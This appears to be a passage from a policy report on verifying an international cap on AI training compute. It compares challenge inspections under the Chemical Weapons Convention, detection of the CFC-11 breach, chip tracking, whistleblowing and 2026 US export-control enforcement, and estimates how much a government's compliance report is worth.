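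Asking before inspecting has the drawback of warning the suspect. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case. They thought many countries would take offence at a challenge without private talks beforehand, but that such talks could give a violator time to remove evidence. They recommended talks for minor doubts and a challenge inspection for serious ones.

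### How a challenge inspection works

The rules are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. It must explain its concern, but the convention sets no standard of evidence. The OPCW's Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and chooses the team, which may not include nationals of either country.

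The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, but the threshold stays at 31, so if the United States accused China, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs a majority to go ahead.

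If the inspectors arrive as soon as the rules allow, the latest times for an undeclared site are:

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host government learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The team lands at the agreed point of entry |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host proposes a different perimeter if it rejects the one in the request |
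| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts watching the exits |
| 120 | The host lets the team in; if they still disagree about the perimeter, the host's version stands |
| 204 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |

At most declared sites, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and admit it after a briefing of no more than three hours. Including the 12 hours' notice, the process can take up to 39 hours.

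These times assume that the inspectors can travel at once. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) found that 51 of the 193 member states had not named a point of entry and 20 had not supplied usable visa information. The time limit for access starts when the team lands, so any delay in getting there adds to the total time.

Watching the exits would be much less useful at a data centre than at a chemical plant. Even at a chemical plant, inspectors may search lorries but not people or their private cars. Tucker reports that in one trial, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change and the team could not check them all. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a storage drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket, and a network link of 100 gigabits a second could send it in 80 seconds. A compute treaty would therefore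 need to require sites to preserve records from the moment they are notified of an inspection, and would need network taps to show what data left the building.

The 84 hours would probably be enough to check a sample of serial numbers and collect the records for a set of re-runs. But the staff would have to include experts in forensic computing. The OPCW did not recruit any, according to Tucker, and the state under inspection could limit access to computerised records.

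After the inspection, the Council decides whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can make it pay some of the cost. In grave cases, members can take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

### Why no state has requested one

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

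Tucker's experts thought that accusers feared the political cost, a retaliatory inspection request and the exposure of their intelligence sources. Documents sent to the Council reach many governments and are likely to leak. An accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, because people expect such a rare measure to produce proof. The experts would have liked one or two challenge inspections a year, so that requesting one became less exceptional.

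The OPCW has also responded to the use or threatened use of chemical weapons by sending special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, under arrangements that members made for each case. These arrangements suited the circumstances better than challenge inspections, which the convention's drafters had designed for a different political world. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues, however, that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018.

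Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, say that states tend not to use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. This reason matters more for AI because the main suspects under a compute cap would be companies in the great powers themselves.

### Whether inspectors would arrive in time

The example firm could reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 days with all its chips, so a breach could be over before inspectors got in. The table shows how much of a run would be complete when they entered, if notice went out on the day it started. The last column adds a 12-day query:

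| Run | After 39 hours (declared site) | After 5 days (other sites) | After 17 days (query first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, all chips | 6% | 17% | 59% |
| 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the chips | 6% | 17% | 59% |
| 10^26 FLOP, all chips | 56% | Over | Over |
| 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the chips | Over | Over | Over |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone suspects a run on its first day, which is unlikely. Still, the CWC's timetable could work for a high cap, because the largest clusters would be at declared sites, where inspectors get access faster. The five-day wait would apply mostly to hidden sites, which would probably be smaller and need months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

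Under the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose, the procedure is too slow to stop a run. The example firm could finish one in 42 minutes, before the Director-General had to acknowledge the request. Inspectors could only find out afterwards what had happened, and by then the company could have copied the model.

The lower the cap, the more verification has to depend on evidence that already exists when suspicion arises. Retained logs let inspectors reconstruct a run that has ended, but privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping them than cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' prompts and the model's answers would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of producing the answers, but they suggest deleting such data quickly, perhaps after days, if nothing looks wrong. That would be too soon for the procedure above, which would need the records for at least 17 days plus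 the time it took someone to notice a problem. Keeping only a random sample, which Baker and colleagues also suggest, would make longer storage easier to accept.

Continuous monitoring removes the need for inspectors to travel to a site for each inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. At a data centre, meters and taps could do some of this monitoring.

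A pause would also give investigators more time. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verification body demand that a company switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. At a rough rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, switching off a million H100s for five days would cost about $240 million, and every customer would lose service. Pausing only a suspicious cluster of 100,000 would cost about $24 million. It would be worth considering when the evidence is strong and the cap is low.

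### Inspections without an accuser

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot open an investigation themselves, as OPCW (2025) reminded members when allegations of chemical weapons use were growing. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state would have to accuse a great power.

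Using anomalies to choose which sites to inspect might make American warrants easier to get, since courts accept neutral selection criteria. But a government could still refuse the inspectors. The system also works only where there is equipment to produce an anomaly, so finding hidden sites would still depend on informants, intelligence and states willing to make accusations.

The choice of trigger would also be contentious, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it open. If inspectors tested 100 clusters once a month with a method that wrongly raises the alarm 1% of the time, they would run 1,200 tests and get about 12 false alarms a year. If one cluster broke the cap that year, and the test had a 90% chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 14 would be real.

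Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. If they own the same share of the clusters, eight or nine of the 12 false alarms would involve them. An American president might tolerate the resulting inspections for a year or two, but each one would give the treaty's opponents another example of foreigners searching an innocent firm.

A lower cap leads to more false alarms because the tests have to be more frequent. Catching a run that uses all the example firm's chips to reach 10^26 FLOP would mean testing every three days, which would produce about 122 false alarms a year.

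A second test before any visit would prevent many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, monthly testing would produce about one false alarm every eight years instead of 12 a year, and the chance of catching a real breach would fall only from 90% to 81%. In practice the errors would probably be related, since an unusual but honest way of serving customers might set off both tests.

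It would be sensible to make only the early steps automatic. One alarm would lead to a query and a re-run from the stored records, and a second, from a different kind of sensor, would lead to a managed visit. States would keep the right to request a challenge inspection. The automatic steps would let staff act without making an accusation, and most false alarms would be resolved before a visit was needed.

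### How much doubt to accept

Better sensors can reduce false alarms, but governments still have to decide how many inspections to accept. In 1963, Moscow proposed three inspections a year and Washington proposed seven. Both numbers were political choices, as Daley argues in War on the Rocks.

If the same quotas applied to the AI example, with 13 alarms in a year, 12 of them false, and inspectors unable to tell which is real, three inspections would have a 23% chance of including the real one and seven would have a 54% chance. More data would not settle whether either chance is high enough, because a government that mainly fears espionage might think 23% enough to deter cheating, while one that fears a secret model might think even 54% dangerously low.

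If inspectors cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, they would get about one false alarm a year but miss more real breaches. States should negotiate this rate openly, together with the cap, because whoever sets it later in a technical committee will in effect decide how much cheating goes undetected.

### Who refused

A refusal by a company and a refusal by its government justify different conclusions. If an American company turns inspectors away and its government promptly seeks a warrant, the verification body can record the site as unchecked. It can't yet conclude that the United States has broken the treaty, and it can conclude little about the company, which may have refused on principle. A delay may also be nobody's fault, since Tucker notes that if a site has several owners who all refuse, the American government needs a separate warrant for each.

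The government's own conduct is more informative. Inspectors can ask how soon it applied for a warrant, whether it protected the records, and what it offered in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to limit access for constitutional or national security reasons, but not to hide a violation. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. For a data centre, that might mean using sealed records to re-run computations in a trusted cluster.

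If the government itself keeps the inspectors out and offers no alternative, the body can find that the state has broken its duty to give access. This applies whether China refuses on grounds of secrecy or an American president vetoes access. Such a finding would not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat non-cooperation as a breach in itself and also presume that the state is hiding a substantive breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

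There is good reason to presume guilt when a government refuses access. Tucker's experts expected a violator to refuse entry rather than let inspectors find proof, because refusing would do less political damage. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites also concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, which makes a total refusal harder to excuse. But honest governments also refuse access, and presuming guilt would turn each of those refusals into a diplomatic crisis.

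A compute treaty could avoid some of this by counting the entire capacity of a site where access is refused as unexplained computation from the day access was due. Under this rule, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The verification body would then have to report that it could not confirm compliance, regardless of who refused access or why.

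## When other states can believe a government's report on its own companies

A verification body will get most of its information about a company through that company's government, which collects the declarations, answers the queries and applies for the warrants. The government then tells other states whether its companies stayed under the cap, and those states have to decide how much to believe it.

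Other states have good reasons to doubt a government's report on its own companies. A government gains wealth and military power from its companies' lead. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter AI rules because each country feared falling behind the other. A government that won't slow its companies down with a domestic law may not want to tell other states that one of them broke a limit either. Regulators also usually rely on the developer to tell them how many FLOP a training run used. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, accepts that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

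A government can wrongly report compliance because a company deceived it, because it did not look, or because it colluded with the company. Different evidence would reveal each of these.

If a company is deceiving its government, other firms' records may expose the deception. A cloud provider's bills may show that the company used more computing than it declared, or a manufacturer may have shipped chips that appear in no company's inventory. The government is a potential ally of other states in such cases, and should investigate quickly when one of them shows it the evidence.

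Other states can judge whether a government is checking its companies by asking how many inspections it has carried out, how many qualified people it employs, how long it took to follow up tips, and whether it has ever penalised anyone. A regulator that has examined hundreds of training runs without finding even a clerical error has probably not examined them closely.

Collusion between a company and its government is the hardest to detect because their records will match. Outsiders would need evidence that neither controls, such as satellite images, a foreign supplier's records, intelligence, or testimony from an employee who has left the country.

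### CFC-11

Evidence of this kind exposed a breach of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Member states must report to a UN secretariat any production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. According to their reports, production had ended by the start of 2010. Scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster from then on, even though old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013.

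Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or about 25%, since 2012. Changes in the stratosphere might have made the rise look up to twice as large as it was. But reported production had been close to zero since 2006 and leaks from old foam did not seem to explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again without reporting it.

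Measurements from remote stations around the world could show that CFC-11 emissions had risen, but not exactly where. To locate the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which catch polluted air from the Asian mainland, and traced the air back with wind data. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) found that eastern China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The study found no significant increase from any other country in eastern Asia.

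The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already investigated on the ground in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China's environment ministry inspected factories that year and reported some illegal production and use, though much less than atmospheric measurements implied.

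Emissions then fell. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), published by the American government's atmospheric science agency:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (to 2018 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals, an ingredient of CFC-11 and a usual by-product of making it, rose and fell there in a similar pattern, which suggests that factories had been producing new CFC-11 and then largely stopped. Nobody has identified where the rest of the excess came from, because the monitoring stations do not cover the whole world. A scientist quoted by the University of Bristol said the treaty's members were extending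 measurements to other key regions in response.

The scientists did not need China's permission to take these measurements, and they published their methods, so China could not easily dismiss the findings as a rival's accusation. But the measurements could not show who had known about the production. The later crackdown makes deception by the producers, or neglect by local officials, seem more likely than collusion by the national government.

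The case is less encouraging as a guide to AI. China gave up very little by closing illegal chemical plants, but reporting a forbidden training run would expose one of its most valuable companies. Discovery was also slow, with the first paper appearing about six years after the rise began. A forbidden training run could be over within weeks, and the model could be in use for years before anyone found out.

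### Looking for hidden clusters

A training run releases nothing that a station in another country could sample. The nearest equivalent to measuring CFC-11 globally would be counting the world's AI chips. So few factories make them that a verification body could add up production and subtract the chips that states had declared. As with the remote stations, a difference would show that chips were unaccounted for but not where they were.

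At present the balance would be too rough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not linked to a named owner, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Since the example firm has that many chips, the gap is far too large to leave unexplained.

Satellite images can narrow the search because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover 2,000 square metres, yet it would probably have a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

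The usual estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single open study. Its image-recognition program found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the study did not test sites that anyone had tried to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest that someone cheating could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

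Power records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a verification body to check each one against the declarations. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity, so the smaller data centres are hard to pick out. A company could also build its data centre inside a power station, so that little of its electricity use showed up on the grid.

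### Following the sales

Chip makers' sales records can reveal a discrepancy in a government's report long before anyone finds the building where the missing chips are kept. But these records show only the first buyer, and a smuggler can forge the records of later sales. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, while the real servers went on to China. An inspector who only read the labels would have missed the swap. Inspectors should therefore make some of the chips in a sample perform a calculation, to check that they are real.

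A company's accounts can reveal a customer's identity. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a single technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that Singapore provided nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. A figure like this is a reason to ask questions, but it is not evidence of a breach, because a company can buy chips through one country and use them in another.

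A company's published models may give other states evidence of how it trained them. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled such chips. If this method holds up, a state could use it to examine a rival's published model without anyone's permission. It would reveal the type of chip but not the number of FLOP, and it would not work on a model that the company did not release.

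This evidence is more useful for finding undeclared chips than undeclared training runs. If a company secretly trained a model on declared chips, the satellite images, sales records and accounts would all look normal. Meters and re-runs at the site might reveal the training, but otherwise the verification body would need someone who knew about it to come forward.

### People who know

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think it could start with relatively little preparation. Its effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten people, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200. The 1% is an invented figure, and a company that picked its most loyal engineers would be less likely to be reported.

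Rewards could make whistleblowing more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million after three people reported that it was misusing customers' money. The three received $83 million of that sum. A comparable scheme for AI would have to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which may be involved in the violation.

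Inspectors can also interview staff. If they regularly interview many employees, a potential whistleblower can meet them without drawing attention, and the company cannot easily prevent the meeting. To mislead inspectors about a training run, several engineers would have to tell the same false story. However, some people lie well, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse improved lie-detection technology.

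Intelligence agencies can look for any kind of violation and don't need the other side's consent. They are the most likely source of evidence of collusion, since they may intercept messages between a company and its government. But other states can't easily check what an agency tells them, and the agency may refuse to explain how it knows. Many governments would want further evidence, because they remember that American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 turned out to be false.

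### How open each country is

The United States and China are about equally visible from space, but otherwise they differ a great deal. The last two columns are judgements based on the laws and cases described so far:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Visible without consent | Visible without consent |
| Power and building permits | A site's location and size | Often public, through local hearings and utility filings | Mostly in the hands of the state |
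| Chip sales | Chips missing from a declaration | Nvidia and other suppliers hold records that the government can demand | Foreign suppliers know about imports, but only China knows how many Huawei chips went where |
| Company accounts | Purchases and large customers | Detailed for listed companies, sparse for private laboratories | Useful for companies listed abroad, sparse for most others |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret runs at declared sites, and collusion | Employees risk their careers, but can go to journalists, Congress or the courts | Employees risk prosecution for espionage |
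| Foreign intelligence | Any violation | Unknown | Unknown |

American openness has limits, and Baker and colleagues cite a report that one leading AI company suppressed whistleblowers. Still, Beijing could learn much about American companies from newspapers, while Washington would depend more on satellites, intelligence and formal access to learn about Chinese ones. The two governments would therefore start negotiations with different ideas of how much inspection is necessary.

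Other countries can provide some of the evidence needed to check a government's report on its own companies. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records would give other states a second source of information about Chinese companies that rent computing capacity in Malaysia.

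### Whether Washington polices its own companies

American openness would help little if the government refused to act on what it knew. The best recent test is its enforcement of restrictions on chip exports to China, and the results were mixed as of late November 2026.

Much of the dispute concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted technology to China, while the company says its business is lawful. According to the government's timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department took over a criminal investigation.

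On 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said the department was holding back stricter export controls. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the 16 November rule themselves. That rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to the new rule, the government never enforced.

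The government also intervened on behalf of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about her. President Trump pressed for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, as quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% that day.

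The board said that input from senior officials had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026) noted in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the board did not name the officials or say what their assurances were based on, and that federal investigations were still open. Other states could hardly accept this kind of assurance about a compute cap, because unnamed officials would be vouching for a valuable company without showing evidence and before investigators had finished.

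ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule, partly because of Huang's return. The department will decide licence applications case by case, using factors the rule doesn't specify. Fedasiuk called the rule a major step but said everything would depend on enforcement.

The government did, however, issue the rule, and the criminal investigation continues. The department also returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme to stop its chips reaching banned countries through intermediaries or unauthorised cloud services (Kommersant's *Nvidia заявила об ужесточении экспортного контроля* (2026)). Foreigners also know about most of these failings because a senator, several congressional committees and the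 American press have pursued them.

A government that hesitated to enforce export controls would probably hesitate more to enforce a compute cap. Export controls are meant to hold back a rival, so strict enforcement serves an American strategic goal even though it costs American companies sales. Enforcing a cap would slow the American companies themselves.

China's government has a different problem with honest reporting. According to Fedasiuk, Beijing insists that no chips are being smuggled and that Chinese laboratories do not depend on foreign computing. But ChinaTalk estimates that these laboratories rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s usable for frontier training. To declare training runs on those chips truthfully, Beijing would have to abandon its public position. This would be easier if declarations stayed confidential.

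### What a report is worth

A little arithmetic shows why a report of compliance changes so little. Suppose another state thinks there is a 20% chance that a company broke the cap this year, and the company's government then reports that it complied. If there was no breach, the government would always say this. If there was one, assume it would say the same thing 95% of the time, whether because the company deceived it, because it didn't look, or because it colluded. The chance of a breach after the report is

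0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 19%

The report has lowered the chance by only one percentage point, because a violator's government would almost always have issued it too.

Now suppose that, instead of a report, there is an independent check that catches 70% of breaches and raises a false alarm at 5% of honest companies. If it finds nothing, the chance of a breach is

0.20 × 0.30 / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

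If the check raises an alarm, the chance rises to 78%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a verdict. The table repeats the calculation for states that start with more or less suspicion:

| Chance of a breach beforehand | After a report of compliance | After one clean check | After two clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 24% | 9% |

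The last column assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. A second satellite company photographing the same roof adds little to the first. Combining methods that look for different kinds of breach would work better. Suppose half of all breaches happen at hidden sites, and satellites find 90% of those sites. Satellites would then catch only 45% of all breaches, and a clean result would lower the chance of a breach from 20% to 13%. A check on declared chips, such as re-running samples of their work, would cover much of what the satellites miss.

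A government can make its reports more believable by sometimes reporting breaches by its own companies. If other states expected it to reveal half of all breaches, a report of compliance would lower their estimate of the chance of a breach from 20% to 11%. They would have to expect it to reveal about 68% of breaches for its report to lower their estimate as much as the independent check would. A government that has already fined one of its leading laboratories for a breach is much more believable when it says that the others complied. The treaty should therefore not punish a state for a breach that it found and reported itself, because that would give governments another reason not to look for breaches.

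### What each side would want to see

The US government would mainly want to know about Chinese companies' activity that it can't observe, including activity at domestic clusters built with Huawei chips, for which no foreign supplier has sales records, and at rented clusters in Southeast Asia. American inspectors in China would help with the domestic clusters. Checking the rented ones would require cooperation from Malaysia and other host countries, or from the companies that own the buildings.

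The Chinese government can already learn roughly how many chips American companies hold, but not how much computation went into each model. It would also want evidence that the US government enforces the cap against companies the president favours. Chinese inspectors at American sites could provide part of this information, unless the president rejected them all. A published record of investigations and penalties would provide some of the rest.

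States without large clusters have few means of checking the United States or China, and they may suspect that the two will protect each other as well as their own companies. Reciprocal access would normally reassure them somewhat, since China has a strong reason to expose an American breach, and an American company cleared by Chinese inspectors has probably complied. But if both governments had broken the cap, or wanted a trade deal more than a dispute, both might keep quiet. Trump's explanation that Lutnick had wanted to protect relations with China shows that this concern is realistic.

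Inspectors from other countries would make such a bargain harder to keep secret. They might also be acceptable at sites where the United States would not admit Chinese nationals or China would not admit Americans. But they would not be completely independent, because many of their governments need American chips or Chinese customers. Under the American rule of November 2026, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties, and a government at risk of these might not want one of its citizens to accuse an American company. Teams from several regions, paid and protected by the verification body, would be harder to pressure.

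| | Washington | Beijing | States without large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does China have undeclared chips or runs, at home or abroad? | How much do American laboratories train, and does Washington punish breaches? | Are the two powers shielding their companies or each other? |
| Reciprocal access | Helps in China, but not at rented sites elsewhere | Helps, unless the president bars Chinese inspectors | Helps only while the two remain willing to accuse each other |
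| Third-country inspectors | Useful at sites closed to Americans | Useful at sites closed to Chinese nationals | The most useful of the three, if the inspectors are free from pressure |
| Published summaries | Add little to what access provides | Show how often the US acts against its own companies | Essential, because these states may receive nothing else |

A published summary would have to include more than a finding of "compliant". For each country, the verification body could publish the number of sites it inspected, how many of them it chose itself, how often anyone refused access and how long each dispute lasted. It could also publish the share of chip-hours that remained unexplained and the number of cases it marked "cannot confirm". None of this would reveal a model's weights or training method. In a country with only two or three large companies, though, the body might have to give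 the chip-hour figure as a range so that competitors could not work out each other's figures.

Whether other states can believe a report also depends on the route the information takes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm that the notice existed before providing the chips. A compute treaty could require both companies to send a hash of their records to the verification body when they file with the government. The government would still see the records first, but it could not change a figure later without being detected.

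The Board also suggests neutral data centres, which states would build and guard together for the most sensitive work. If the United States, China and several smaller states helped to run one, each could watch the same re-run of a company's records and learn the result at the same time. None would have to rely on another government's report of the result, but they would still have to ask whether the company had supplied all its records.
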